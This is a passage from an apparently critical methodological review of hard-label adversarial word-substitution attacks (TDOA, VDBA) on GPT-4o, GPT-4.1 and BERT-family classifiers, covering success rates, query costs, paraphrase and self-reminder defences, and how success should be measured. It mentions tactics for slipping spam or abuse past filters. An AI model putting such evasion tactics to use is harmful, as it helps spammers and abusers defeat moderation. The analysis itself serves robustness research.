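The farthest label comes from the embeddings and the current label from the surrogate, so the two can be the same. With so little training, the surrogate may wrongly assign C₀ to a text whose farthest label is C₀. Every substitution then makes the surrogate more certain of that label, and the attack continues until it reaches the similarity threshold or the last word.

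### Results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

For the LLM experiments, Wang and colleagues use the Emotion and SST5 datasets. TDOA-1 submits one altered version of each text. TDOA-5 submits five and counts a success if any of them changes the label. They compare TDOA with five attacks that also work from hard labels. CE Attack is the confidence-elicitation method of Formento and colleagues, and Emoji Attack uses sequences of emoji. HQA and Leap substitute words. *LimeAttack* (2023) uses LIME, a technique for explaining a single prediction, to estimate which words matter. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

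| Attack | Emotion, GPT-4o | Emotion, GPT-4.1 | SST5, GPT-4o | SST5, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE Attack | 58.0% (16.9) | 60.3% (15.2) | 55.6% (12.1) | 66.8% (16.2) |
| Emoji Attack | 49.9% (8.8) | 46.0% (9.5) | 49.6% (9.7) | 45.3% (9.1) |
| HQA | 32.4% (6.8) | 32.4% (6.9) | 36.3% (6.9) | 32.4% (6.9) |
| Leap | 30.3% (6.7) | 29.3% (6.6) | 36.2% (7.1) | 29.3% (6.6) |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% (26.0) | 24.9% (26.0) | 31.1% (25.5) | 30.5% (25.6) |
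| TDOA-1 | 40.8% (1) | 50.3% (1) | 32.0% (1) | 50.8% (1) |
| TDOA-5 | 63.7% (5) | 75.2% (5) | 56.1% (5) | 80.7% (5) |

TDOA-1 does well for an attack that gets no feedback on the text it is altering, but CE Attack beats it in all four columns, by 10 to 24 points. Emoji Attack beats it on both datasets with GPT-4o, and even HQA and Leap beat it on SST5 with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues write that TDOA-1 outperforms other methods limited to fewer than 30 queries per text, but their table contradicts this, because every rival in it uses fewer than 30 queries on average.

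The comparison isn't entirely fair to TDOA-1, since CE Attack changes the texts more. CE Attack's average similarity scores are between 0.926 and 0.943, so its altered texts are at least twice as far from the originals as TDOA-1's. With a looser threshold, TDOA-1 might close some of the gap. CE Attack also doesn't work against a filter that returns only a label, which is all TDOA needs.

CE Attack's success rates are much higher here than in the tests by Formento and colleagues, which used smaller and presumably weaker models. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences with only two labels, they reported 19.7% for Llama-3-8B and 17.9% for Mistral-7B. A small model should be easier to fool than GPT-4.1, so the closely spaced labels here probably explain most of the difference, as with VDBA. TDOA-1's rates of 32.0 to 50.8% would probably be far lower on a task with two distant labels.

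TDOA-1 succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o, by 9.5 points on Emotion and 18.8 on SST5. The more capable model wasn't more robust here, though two models are too few to show a trend. Wang and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as victim models, but their tables have no attack results for either. All four models are from 2025 or earlier.

Several other details look wrong. The text gives 69.37% as TDOA-5's average on SST5, but the two values in the table, 56.1% and 80.7%, average 68.4%. With GPT-4.1, HQA's success rate, similarity score and query count are identical on both datasets, and so are Leap's. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied the entries. The introduction still has "XX" where a maximum success rate should be. These errors don't change the overall pattern of results, but they are a reason not to trust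 differences of a point or less, such as TDOA-5's 0.5-point lead over CE Attack on SST5 with GPT-4o.

### The gain from four more candidates

VDBA's theorem about extra surrogates also provides a benchmark for extra candidates. Against GPT-4o on Emotion, one candidate succeeds 40.8% of the time, so five independent candidates would produce at least one success 92.7% of the time (1 − 0.592⁵). TDOA-5 reached 63.7%.

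| Victim model and dataset | One candidate | Five, if independent | Five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 92.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 97.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 85.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 97.1% | 80.7% |

The shortfall is expected because the candidates all come from one surrogate and, as with VDBA, some texts are harder to flip than others. The first candidate is also supposed to be the best. With GPT-4o on Emotion, the first candidate succeeded on 40.8% of the texts, and at least one of the other four succeeded on about 39% of the rest. That is the rate four independent attempts would reach if each worked 11 or 12% of the time.

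Chance may also account for part of the gain, because LLMs can label the same text differently when they choose their words partly at random. Suppose that GPT-4o changes its label for an unaltered review 5% of the time. If those changes were independent, sending the same review five times would give at least one different label 22.6% of the time, with no attack. The true figure would be lower because, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, a model's repeated ratings of one item are correlated. It would be close to zero if the researchers had switched the randomness off. Wang and colleagues don't report a control that sent each original text five times, which would show how much of the gain is noise.

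They also don't explain how they generate the four extra candidates or how they rank the five.

### Counting the queries

The query counts in the table leave out the fifty queries that the attacker used to get labels, although Wang and colleagues describe the column as the total number of queries. If she then attacks N texts with one submission each, the average cost per text is

(50 + N) / N.

With five submissions it is (50 + 5N) / N.

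| Texts attacked (N) | One candidate | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 55 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 5.05 |
| 2,210 (the SST5 test set) | 1.02 | 5.02 |

The claim of one query per text is therefore nearly right for an attacker with a thousand texts, but an attacker who attacks only the fifty texts she had labelled uses two queries per text. Wang and colleagues don't say how many texts they attacked. The fifty labels cost only about 3.5 cents at the GPT-4o prices used earlier, but they matter more when each one puts an account at risk.

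TDOA-1's single query per text is the submission itself. VDBA's attacker also submits each finished text, but *No Query, No Access* counts that as zero queries. Counted the same way, TDOA-1 uses 50/N queries per text, and the difference between the two attacks is the fifty labels.

TDOA-5 can take more than five queries per text, because the attacker has to find out which candidates worked. If she wants a particular label, such as "not spam", she can look for it in the service's responses. If any change of label will do, she also needs the service's label for the original text. She already has this label for the first fifty texts but needs one more query for each of the others. If those fifty are among the N texts she attacks, she makes N queries for original labels and 5N for candidates, or six per text.

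The attacker can save queries by stopping at the first success. On Emotion with GPT-4o, 40.8% of texts need only one submission, so with five candidates per text the average can't exceed 0.408 × 1 + 0.592 × 5, or about 3.4. This works only if the service shows her each result before she sends the next candidate. A spammer who can't see which version reaches the inbox has to send all five, and the versions the filter catches may draw attention to any that get through.

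Query averages for the rival attacks are also hard to compare because they mix successes with quick failures. In tests by Formento and colleagues on SST2 with Llama-3-8B, the hard-label attack SSPAttack averaged 11 queries per text over all attempts but 83 over successful ones. HQA's and Leap's averages of about seven queries may likewise include many attempts that ended almost immediately. CE Attack's averages in the same test were closer, at 22 queries over all attempts and 26 over successful ones.

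Other attackers can also use what they learn from some texts to attack later ones with fewer queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) collected all the queries from earlier attacks on a classifier and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which words are worth changing. This cut the number of queries for later texts by a factor of 3 to 30 with the same success. *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) had already trained a substitute classifier on labels supplied by the target, and it treats the labelling queries as a small overhead. A fairer comparison would let CE Attack or LimeAttack also learn from fifty texts before counting their queries.

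### Classifiers that return several labels

In the multi-label experiments, Wang and colleagues attacked three public classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa and trained on the Reddit collection with 28 categories. They ran the classifiers on the Emotion and SST5 texts. Success is again the share of a text's original labels that the attack removes, so removing one of three labels counts as a third of a success.

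| Dataset and victim | TDOA-1 | TDOA-5 | Best other hard-label attack | Best attack with more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, BERT | 42.3% | 67.3% | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Emotion, DistilBERT | 52.9% | 76.3% | 24.9% | 39.0% |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 41.6% | 66.2% | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| SST5, BERT | 32.1% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| SST5, DistilBERT | 46.1% | 69.7% | 24.5% | 37.6% |
| SST5, RoBERTa | 29.3% | 43.3% | 22.2% | 28.4% |

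TDOA-1 leads in every row. It beats the best hard-label attack by about 17 points on average, and attacks that use probabilities or gradients by 1 to 14 points. This is the strongest result for the method, and it fits the argument that attacks following a single label do badly when there are several.

The competing attacks weren't built for this task, though. An attack that stops as soon as the top label changes makes no attempt to remove the others, and a modest change to its stopping rule, such as tracking the summed probability of all the original labels, might close much of the gap. It is also unclear how CE Attack was run on a BERT classifier, since it relies on the victim model stating its confidence and a BERT classifier can't answer questions. CE Attack removed only 15 to 27% of the labels in these tests, although it had led the one-candidate attacks on the GPT models.

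TDOA-1 loses its advantage when the victims return a single label. On SST5 it changed the label of 50.6% of texts for DistilBERT and 42.5% for RoBERTa, about the same as VDBA achieved on similar models without any labels. TextBugger, an older attack on characters and words, reached 79.1% and 69.1% with 40 to 49 queries, while TDOA-5 reached 82.7% and 76.8%. TDOA-5's result is still good, because TextBugger uses probabilities, which TDOA's attacker doesn't have.

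Wang and colleagues extend the idea to machine translation, treating each possible translation as a label in an infinite set. They measure the drop in the translation's quality score as a fraction of the original score, so 0.64 means a 64% loss. According to the abstract, TDOA surpasses earlier results "by up to 0.64", but in the table 0.64 is TDOA's largest drop, not its margin over earlier methods. The earlier method PROTES also reached 0.64 on the same test, with lower similarity scores and many more queries.

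### Two defences

An operator who suspects such attacks could add a warning to the prompt or change the text before the LLM classifies it. Wang and colleagues tested both defences against TDOA-1. The self-reminder defence puts a caution about adversarial examples before and after the text. In the paraphrase defence, GPT-4o rewrites the text while keeping its meaning, and the LLM classifies the rewritten version.

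| Victim and dataset | No defence | Self-reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

The reminder cut the success rate by only 3.5 to 6.8 points. That seems reasonable, since an altered text such as "Mike abhor this lousy food" is an ordinary, slightly clumsy sentence with nothing for the LLM to be cautious about. The reminder also doesn't identify which words the attacker replaced.

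Paraphrasing worked better on Emotion, where it nearly halved the success rate for GPT-4o, and on the multi-label classifiers, where it removed between a quarter and almost half of the attack's effect. On DistilBERT with Emotion texts, for example, the share of labels removed fell from 52.9% to 27.9%. A plausible reason is that rewriting replaces many of the attacker's synonyms with words that GPT-4o is more likely to use. Paraphrasing requires an extra LLM call for every message, including legitimate ones.

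On SST5, paraphrasing gains only 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for GPT-4.1, but the defence may be better than that. Paraphrasing can shift a review from "very negative" to "negative" even when nobody has attacked it. If the researchers compared the label of the paraphrased attack text with that of the original review, the defence itself caused some of the label changes counted in the 44.3%. They don't report how often paraphrasing changes the label of an unaltered review. An operator would need that rate anyway, because the defence would also paraphrase ordinary reviews.

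## What counts as a successful attack

TDOA's 40.8% success rate against GPT-4o on the Emotion texts is the share of texts whose label changed after one submission. Some of those changes may be useless to an attacker. The new label may be a synonym of the old one, GPT-4o may have changed its answer by chance, or the new label may be correct for the altered text. Studies also differ in which texts they count, and that choice alone can more than double the success rate.

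### One set of answers, five rates

To calculate a success rate, a researcher has to choose a test and a denominator. The test compares the classifier's answer for the altered text either with the true label, which human annotators gave the original, or with the classifier's own first answer for the original. The denominator can include all the texts, only those that the classifier labelled correctly at first, or only those for which the attack produced an altered version. Here are ten invented film reviews:

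| Review | True label | First answer | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | negative | negative |
| 2 | negative | negative | neutral |
| 3 | positive | positive | very positive |
| 4 | very negative | very negative | no altered version, so unchanged |
| 5 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| 6 | positive | positive | no altered version, so unchanged |
| 7 | very positive | positive | positive |
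| 8 | negative | very negative | negative |
| 9 | neutral | positive | negative |
| 10 | very positive | positive | no altered version, so unchanged |

| Rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first and wrong afterwards, out of all ten | 2, 3 | 20% |
| Right at first and wrong afterwards, out of the six first labelled correctly | 2, 3 | 33% |
| Different from the first answer, out of all ten | 2, 3, 8, 9 | 40% |
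| Different from the true label, out of all ten | 2, 3, 7, 9, 10 | 50% |
| Different from the first answer, out of the seven with an altered version | 2, 3, 8, 9 | 57% |

The 50% rate is the most misleading because the classifier got four of the ten reviews wrong before the attack, so an attacker who changed nothing would score 40%. Comparing the classifier's answers before and after the attack avoids this problem but counts review 8 as a success, although the attack corrected the classifier's mistake.

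Roth and colleagues start from correctly classified texts, as does *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). This corresponds to the 33% rule. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, which a reader can convert to a success rate. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on 74.5/86.0, or 86.6%, of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

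*No Query, No Access* divides the number of successful adversarial examples by "the total number of all adversarial examples". This may mean all the texts for which VDBA found a candidate that passed its two thresholds. If so, it is the denominator of the 57% rule, and the texts that VDBA couldn't alter are left out. The paper doesn't make this clear, or explain whether it leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. It almost certainly doesn't use the 50% rule. Trained classifiers usually label only a little over half of SST5's sentences correctly, so every attack on SST5 would score above 40% under that rule, but CT-GAT scored 24.80% against RoBERTa.

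Wang and colleagues count an attack on an LLM as successful when the altered text gets a different label from the original. They appear to take the original label from the LLM itself. The 40% rule uses this test, which suits an attacker who can see the classifier's answers but has no annotators. It suits a spammer less well, because she has no reason to attack messages that the filter already lets through. She would want to know what share of her blocked messages reach the inbox after the attack.

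The definition of success also includes the number of attempts allowed. Roth and colleagues generate 48 paraphrases of each text and count one success if any of them fools the classifier and passes their checks. The extra attempts raise the success rate, as TDOA-5's five candidates do, so it isn't comparable with a rate for one attempt.

### Counting when a text has several labels

For classifiers that return several labels, Wang and colleagues measure the share of each text's original labels that the attack removes. They call the average the label intersection attack success rate (LI-ASR). Let Yᵢ be the set of labels that the classifier gives text i before the attack and Y′ᵢ the set afterwards. For n texts,

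LI-ASR = 1 − (1/n) Σ |Yᵢ ∩ Y′ᵢ| / |Yᵢ|,

where the vertical bars count the labels in a set and ∩ keeps the labels that are in both sets. Here are three invented texts:

| Labels before | Labels after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| joy, love, surprise | joy, gratitude | 2/3 |
| anger, annoyance | anger, annoyance, sadness | 0 |
| fear | nervousness | 1 |

The LI-ASR is the average of the last column, or 55.6%. If any difference between the two sets counted as a success, the rate would be 100%; if the attacker had to remove every original label, it would be 33%. When the classifier gives every text exactly one label, LI-ASR is the same as the rule that gave 40% in the ten-review example.

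LI-ASR gives partial credit, which makes sense for research but can mislead an operator. Suppose a filter deletes any comment labelled as an insult or a threat. If an attack removes "insult" from a comment with both labels, LI-ASR records half a success, but the filter still deletes the comment. LI-ASR also ignores labels that an attack adds, so it would not count an attack meant to get a harmless comment deleted. It also depends on the classifier's cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a label whose probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as removed, just like one that falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

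### The number and kind of labels

In one experiment in *No Query, No Access*, VDBA attacked the same SST5 film reviews four times, each time with a RoBERTa classifier trained on a different dataset.

| Training data of the classifier | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news, sorted by sentiment | 3 | 33.76% |
| Film reviews (SST5), sorted by sentiment | 5 | 45.03% |
| Questions (TREC6), sorted by what they ask about | 6 | 19.37% |
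| Reddit comments, sorted by emotion | 28 | 85.68% |

A film review has no correct question type, so in the TREC6 row a success can only mean a change from the classifier's original prediction. The same is true of the other classifiers not trained on SST5, because SST5's annotators used different labels.

The paper's explanation is that the success rate rises with the number of labels when the classifier's task matches the texts. The three sentiment and emotion classifiers fit that pattern, and there is good reason to expect it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the text crosses any boundary between labels. With 28 emotions, many reviews must lie close to a boundary, such as the one between admiration and approval, whereas two labels have only one boundary between them. But the classifiers were also trained on different texts, and with only three of them, the effect of the label count can't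 be separated from the effect of the training texts.

The number of labels alone doesn't predict the success rate. Against a RoBERTa classifier with six labels, VDBA succeeded on 43.60% of TREC6's own questions, more than twice its rate on film reviews sent to a classifier with the same number of labels. On AG News, whose articles are sorted into world, sports, business and science or technology, it succeeded on 41.51% of texts against RoBERTa and 46.33% against DistilBERT. Those four topics are much further apart than "negative" and "very negative", so closely spaced labels can't fully explain VDBA's high rates, at least against trained classifiers.

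A researcher could check how much of a high success rate comes from fine distinctions between labels by scoring the same answers twice, once with the original labels and once with those labels merged into broad groups. Suppose an attack changes the predicted emotion for 86 of 100 reviews, but in 50 of those cases the new emotion is in the same group as the old one, as with admiration and approval. The success rate would be 86% with the original labels and 36% with the groups. The 36% is the more relevant rate for a shop that only wants to know whether its customers are pleased.

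### Two words for one label

Wang and colleagues don't describe merging equivalent labels before comparing them. If they didn't, an answer of "Happy" instead of "Joy", or a difference in capitals or punctuation, could count as a successful attack and inflate their success rates.

The SST5 prompt printed in *No Query, No Access* misspells two of the five labels as "Very negtive" and "Negtive". If GPT-4o received that prompt, it might copy the misspelling for one version of a review and correct it for the other, and a program that compares the two strings would wrongly record a successful attack. The misspellings may exist only in the paper.

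A false success of this kind needs at least one answer outside the list, either before or after the attack. So if 1% of the answers for the originals and 1% of those for the altered texts are outside the list, false successes can't exceed 2% of the texts. Even the small models that Iyer and colleagues tested rarely gave answers outside a list of four categories, though they did so more often with 28. SST5 has five labels and Emotion has six, so false successes probably inflate the published rates for LLMs by a point or two at most. If the prompt doesn't list the labels, the problem could be severe.

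A researcher can prevent this by writing down, before the attack, which answers belong to which label, and by separately counting answers that fit no label. A hand-written list is safer than matching by embeddings, which can mistake a feeling for its opposite.

### Answers that change without an attack

A trained classifier such as RoBERTa normally gives the same text the same label every time. An LLM that chooses its words partly at random may not. Suppose it answers "negative" for a certain review with probability 0.8 and "very negative" with probability 0.2. Two requests for the unaltered review then give different labels with probability

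1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32.

For a review with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the figure is about 2%. Random changes therefore occur mostly in reviews that are hard for the model to classify, and SST5 probably has many of those. Turning off the randomness removes most of the variation, but some can remain because providers process many customers' requests together, and small rounding differences can change the answer when two labels are almost tied.

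*No Query, No Access*, like the TDOA paper, has no control for such changes. A control would take one extra query per text, sending each original twice and reporting the share that gets two different labels. A majority vote over several answers would make both labels steadier, but it helps least on texts whose labels change most often. With five answers per vote, the chance of a disagreement on the review with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 falls from 32% to about 11%. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it falls only from 48% to 43%.

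An attacker could exploit this instability. If a filter lets through 5% of identical copies of a blocked message, a spammer can send the message twenty times and expect one to arrive. That is a weakness of the filter, but it doesn't show that altering the words achieves anything.

### Altered texts that deserve their new label

When labels are finely graded, a small change in meaning can change a text's correct label even if the altered text is very similar to the original. *No Query, No Access* nevertheless claims that a similarity above its threshold of 0.85 "ensures" that the true label stays the same. Most embedding models would give a high similarity score to "I hated every minute of this film" and the same sentence with "hated" replaced by "disliked". A classifier that changes its answer from "very negative" to "negative" is arguably right, yet the change counts as a successful attack.

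Researchers have been arguing about what counts as a successful attack since the early word-substitution attacks. Jin and colleagues had people label the original and altered versions of 100 short film reviews and 100 sentence pairs from a language-inference task. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a similar check with 100 examples per dataset. On IMDB film reviews, people were only 2% less accurate on altered texts than on the originals. The paper suggests that the length of IMDB reviews makes it harder for people to judge whether two versions are identical.

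Morris and colleagues thought such checks were too lenient, partly because of how researchers phrased the question. People asked whether two passages are similar tend to agree if most of the words are the same, even if the meaning has changed. So Morris and colleagues highlighted the differences and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They used 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten judges per example. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one of TextFooler's successes, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The judges often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

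"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. These require a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the original word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts, plus a grammar check.

| | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
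| Meaning rating, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from changes that the stricter limits ruled out. The limits also ruled out some harmless changes, so the stricter rates may be too low. Different limits had also made TextFooler seem to search better than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% with the strict limits), though it needed far more queries.

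The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it doesn't show that the thresholds of 0.85 in VDBA and 0.94 in TDOA, which both measure similarity with T5, are too low. Morris and colleagues provide more useful evidence for judging them, because they removed one limit at a time. When they removed the word-level limit but still held the text to 0.98, success on Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. A score for the whole text evidently lets many bad substitutions through, and TDOA states no other numerical limit.

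In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether single word substitutions preserve meaning. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed people 100 pairs of words without context and 100 with a few words around them. People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") in context. Another attack, PWWS, scored 3.83 for words alone and 2.70 in context. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and some are correct for the word but wrong in a particular sentence, such as "motorbike" for "ride".

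An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of altered texts in which every substitution was acceptable:

share valid ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that people accept. With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, and an attack that changes three is valid 1.4% of the time. By this estimate, only about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve meaning, and about 1% for the worst attack, BAE. The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent of each other. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, and argue that the estimate is more likely to be too generous than too harsh.

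BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four attacks (0.936) and the lowest human ratings. It uses a BERT model to find words that fit in a gap, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "a ___ film". Hauser and colleagues found that substitutions with higher similarity scores were more likely to be acceptable, so the score is somewhat informative, but it can't replace human judgment.

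Their 96% to 99% is a statement about meaning, though, and a classifier's correct label can survive a good deal of damage to the meaning. A review that praises a "motorbike" instead of a "ride" makes little sense but is still favourable. For a success rate, it matters more whether readers would still choose the same label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested that on a larger scale. They had 378 people judge over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, drawn from three collections of reviews and altered by nine word-level attacks. People marked each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Some of the results:

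| Attack | Readers gave the true label | Readers thought a computer had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Readers could learn very little about the original opinion from BAE's altered texts, since guessing between two labels would be right half the time. They did much better with TextFooler's texts, and their results weren't significantly different from those for unaltered texts, consistent with Jin and colleagues' 2019 findings.

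Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. That figure includes ordinary disagreement, since people also missed the true label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. The attacks reduced the share of texts people read correctly from 88.78% to 71.86%, a relative drop of about 19%.

These numbers matter for VDBA because BAE and PSO are two of the five methods it runs against its surrogates. VDBA adds its own similarity threshold, so its altered texts may be better than those from BAE and PSO, but nobody seems to have asked readers to label them. Extra rounds of surrogate training may make the texts worse. On SST5 with RoBERTa, a fourth round raised the success rate from 45.03% to 58.42%, while the average similarity fell from 0.950 to 0.916. Wang and colleagues don't report having human readers check TDOA's texts either. The closest recent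 evidence is from Guo and colleagues in 2026, whose volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of altered short reviews, almost the same share as in 2023.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a classifier by replacing words while keeping the meaning. They often succeeded and needed far less computation than the algorithms. But their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, and no better at keeping the original sentiment. Even with better attack methods, it may be hard to change a few words of a short text in a way that changes a good classifier's prediction but not a reader's judgment.

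### Correcting a reported rate

A reader can estimate how much of a published rate would remain after removing random changes and changes of meaning. Let r be the reported share of texts whose label changed, u the share that would change without an attack, and a the share that the attack itself would change. If the two kinds of change are independent, a label stays the same only when neither occurs, so 1 − r = (1 − u)(1 − a), and

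a = (r − u) / (1 − u).

If 5% of labels change without an attack, TDOA's 40.8% on Emotion with GPT-4o falls to (0.408 − 0.05)/0.95, or 37.7%. If 30% of the texts in that 37.7% have also changed in meaning, 26.4% of the texts remain as real successes. Both the 5% and the 30% are invented. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Labels that change without an attack | No changed meanings | 20% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
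|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.8% | 32.6% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 34.2% | 27.4% | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% | 13.0% |

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because texts near a boundary are both more likely to change at random and easier to attack, but this makes little difference when u is small. The attack accounts for the full 40.8% if it would have changed all of the unstable 5% anyway, and for 35.8% if it would have changed none of them. The correction for meaning has a similar weakness, since it assumes that changed meanings are equally common among the random changes and those the attack caused. It is also the larger correction under most of these assumptions. The 19% loss that follows from Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures is for two labels, and readers would probably reject the original label more often on a task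 with six emotions.

### Attackers who don't need the same meaning

An attacker may not care whether her changes preserve the text's meaning. Morris and colleagues accept that some situations call for fewer constraints. They give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF. These people know that the uploader altered the file to get it past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also write that the right criteria depend on the use case and the threat model.

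The objection is strongest for spam. The recipient has never seen the original message, so its similarity to the new one doesn't matter. A spammer can change the product's description and drop half the sentences, as long as people still understand what she is selling and where to buy it. A similarity threshold of 0.94 would rule out many messages that would work for her. Someone posting abuse can also replace every word, as long as the target still recognises it as abuse. Both attackers need readers to take the text seriously, so clumsy substitutions that look computer-made may hurt them more than a change in meaning would. This is especially true of phishing messages, which have to pass for real mail from a bank.

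The objection is weaker for misinformation. The person spreading a false claim needs readers to take away that particular claim, and adding "reportedly" or changing a name may weaken the claim or make it true. The objection fails completely for a competitor or researcher who wants to show that a classifier makes mistakes, because if the altered review really is neutral, a classifier that calls it neutral is correct. The sentiment benchmarks on which VDBA and TDOA report their rates are closest to this last case.

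Even an attacker who can rewrite a message freely has to preserve something about it. Otherwise, she could send a harmless message and the filter would let it through. For each goal, a study could name the property the altered text must keep, such as "still advertises the pills" or "still insults the target", and have people check for it. It would then count only texts that keep the property and get the label the attacker wants. By that standard, some published success rates would fall, and others would rise because an attacker with more freedom to rewrite would find more texts that work.

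## How much the small dataset adds

Even a careful count of successes doesn't show what caused them. Some of the label changes counted in TDOA's 40.8% success rate may have occurred because the surrogate had learned something about GPT-4o from its fifty texts, while others might have occurred after any plausible rewording. Measuring how much the fifty texts helped requires running the attack again with them corrupted or removed and comparing the success rates.

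### Controls that would separate the two

Three controls would show most of what a reader needs to know:

- Random synonyms: this is the test already suggested for VDBA, which replaces equally many words without guidance. The synonyms should come from the attack's own list, and the result has to pass the same similarity check.
- Shuffled labels: the researcher keeps the auxiliary texts and their labels, but deals the labels out to the texts at random before training the surrogate. The surrogate then knows nothing true about the service, and the rest of the attack runs as before.
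- No surrogate of her own: the attacker asks an LLM to reword the text, or runs a word-substitution attack on a sentiment classifier that somebody else has published. She uses no auxiliary texts.

If random synonyms changed 22% of GPT-4o's labels on Emotion and the attack with shuffled labels changed 28% (both figures are invented), then 12.8 points of the published 40.8%, less than a third, would come from the service's answers to the fifty texts. Another 6 points would come from having some network guide the search. The other 22 would come from rewording alone, including labels that GPT-4o would have changed anyway.

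Wang and colleagues ran none of these controls for VDBA or TDOA. The closest available evidence is their ablations, which replace one part of a method and measure the change.

The closest thing to a control for plain rewording is a test of PromptAttack by Sultana and colleagues. They switched off its limits on how much it could change the text, and its success rate was still near zero. This suggests that unguided rewording achieves almost nothing on spam and hate speech, so a 30% success rate on those tasks would need another explanation. The rate might be much higher on SST5, whose labels are closely spaced, so a researcher needs to run the control on the same task where she claims success.

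### From five texts to two thousand

Wang and colleagues tested VDBA with 5, 10, 20 and 40 victim texts and with the whole test set. The table also includes their tests with public collections and with different numbers of attack methods. VDBA normally runs five methods against its surrogates.

| What the attacker has | SST5, RoBERTa | SST5, DistilBERT | Emotion, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
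| 5 victim texts | 36.53% | 45.27% | 27.55% | 27.35% |
| 10 victim texts | 37.66% | 46.36% | 29.75% | 30.00% |
| 20 victim texts | 37.51% | 46.06% | 30.15% | 29.30% |
| 40 victim texts | 38.51% | 46.61% | 33.25% | 33.30% |
| All victim texts (2,210 or 2,000) | 45.03% | 52.08% | 42.05% | 43.15% |
| Public Reddit comments | 39.46% | 50.36% | 30.15% | 33.60% |
| Public film reviews | 40.00% | 49.82% | 31.05% | 32.45% |
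| All victim texts, one attack method | 23.71% | 31.27% | 32.30% | 31.65% |
| All victim texts, seven attack methods | 50.46% | 56.44% | 43.50% | 46.55% |

An attacker with five texts already reaches 63% to 87% of the success rate with the whole test set. Using the whole test set adds 7 to 16 percentage points but takes at least 400 times as much data. The success rate rises especially slowly on SST5, where going from 5 texts to 40 adds less than 2 points.

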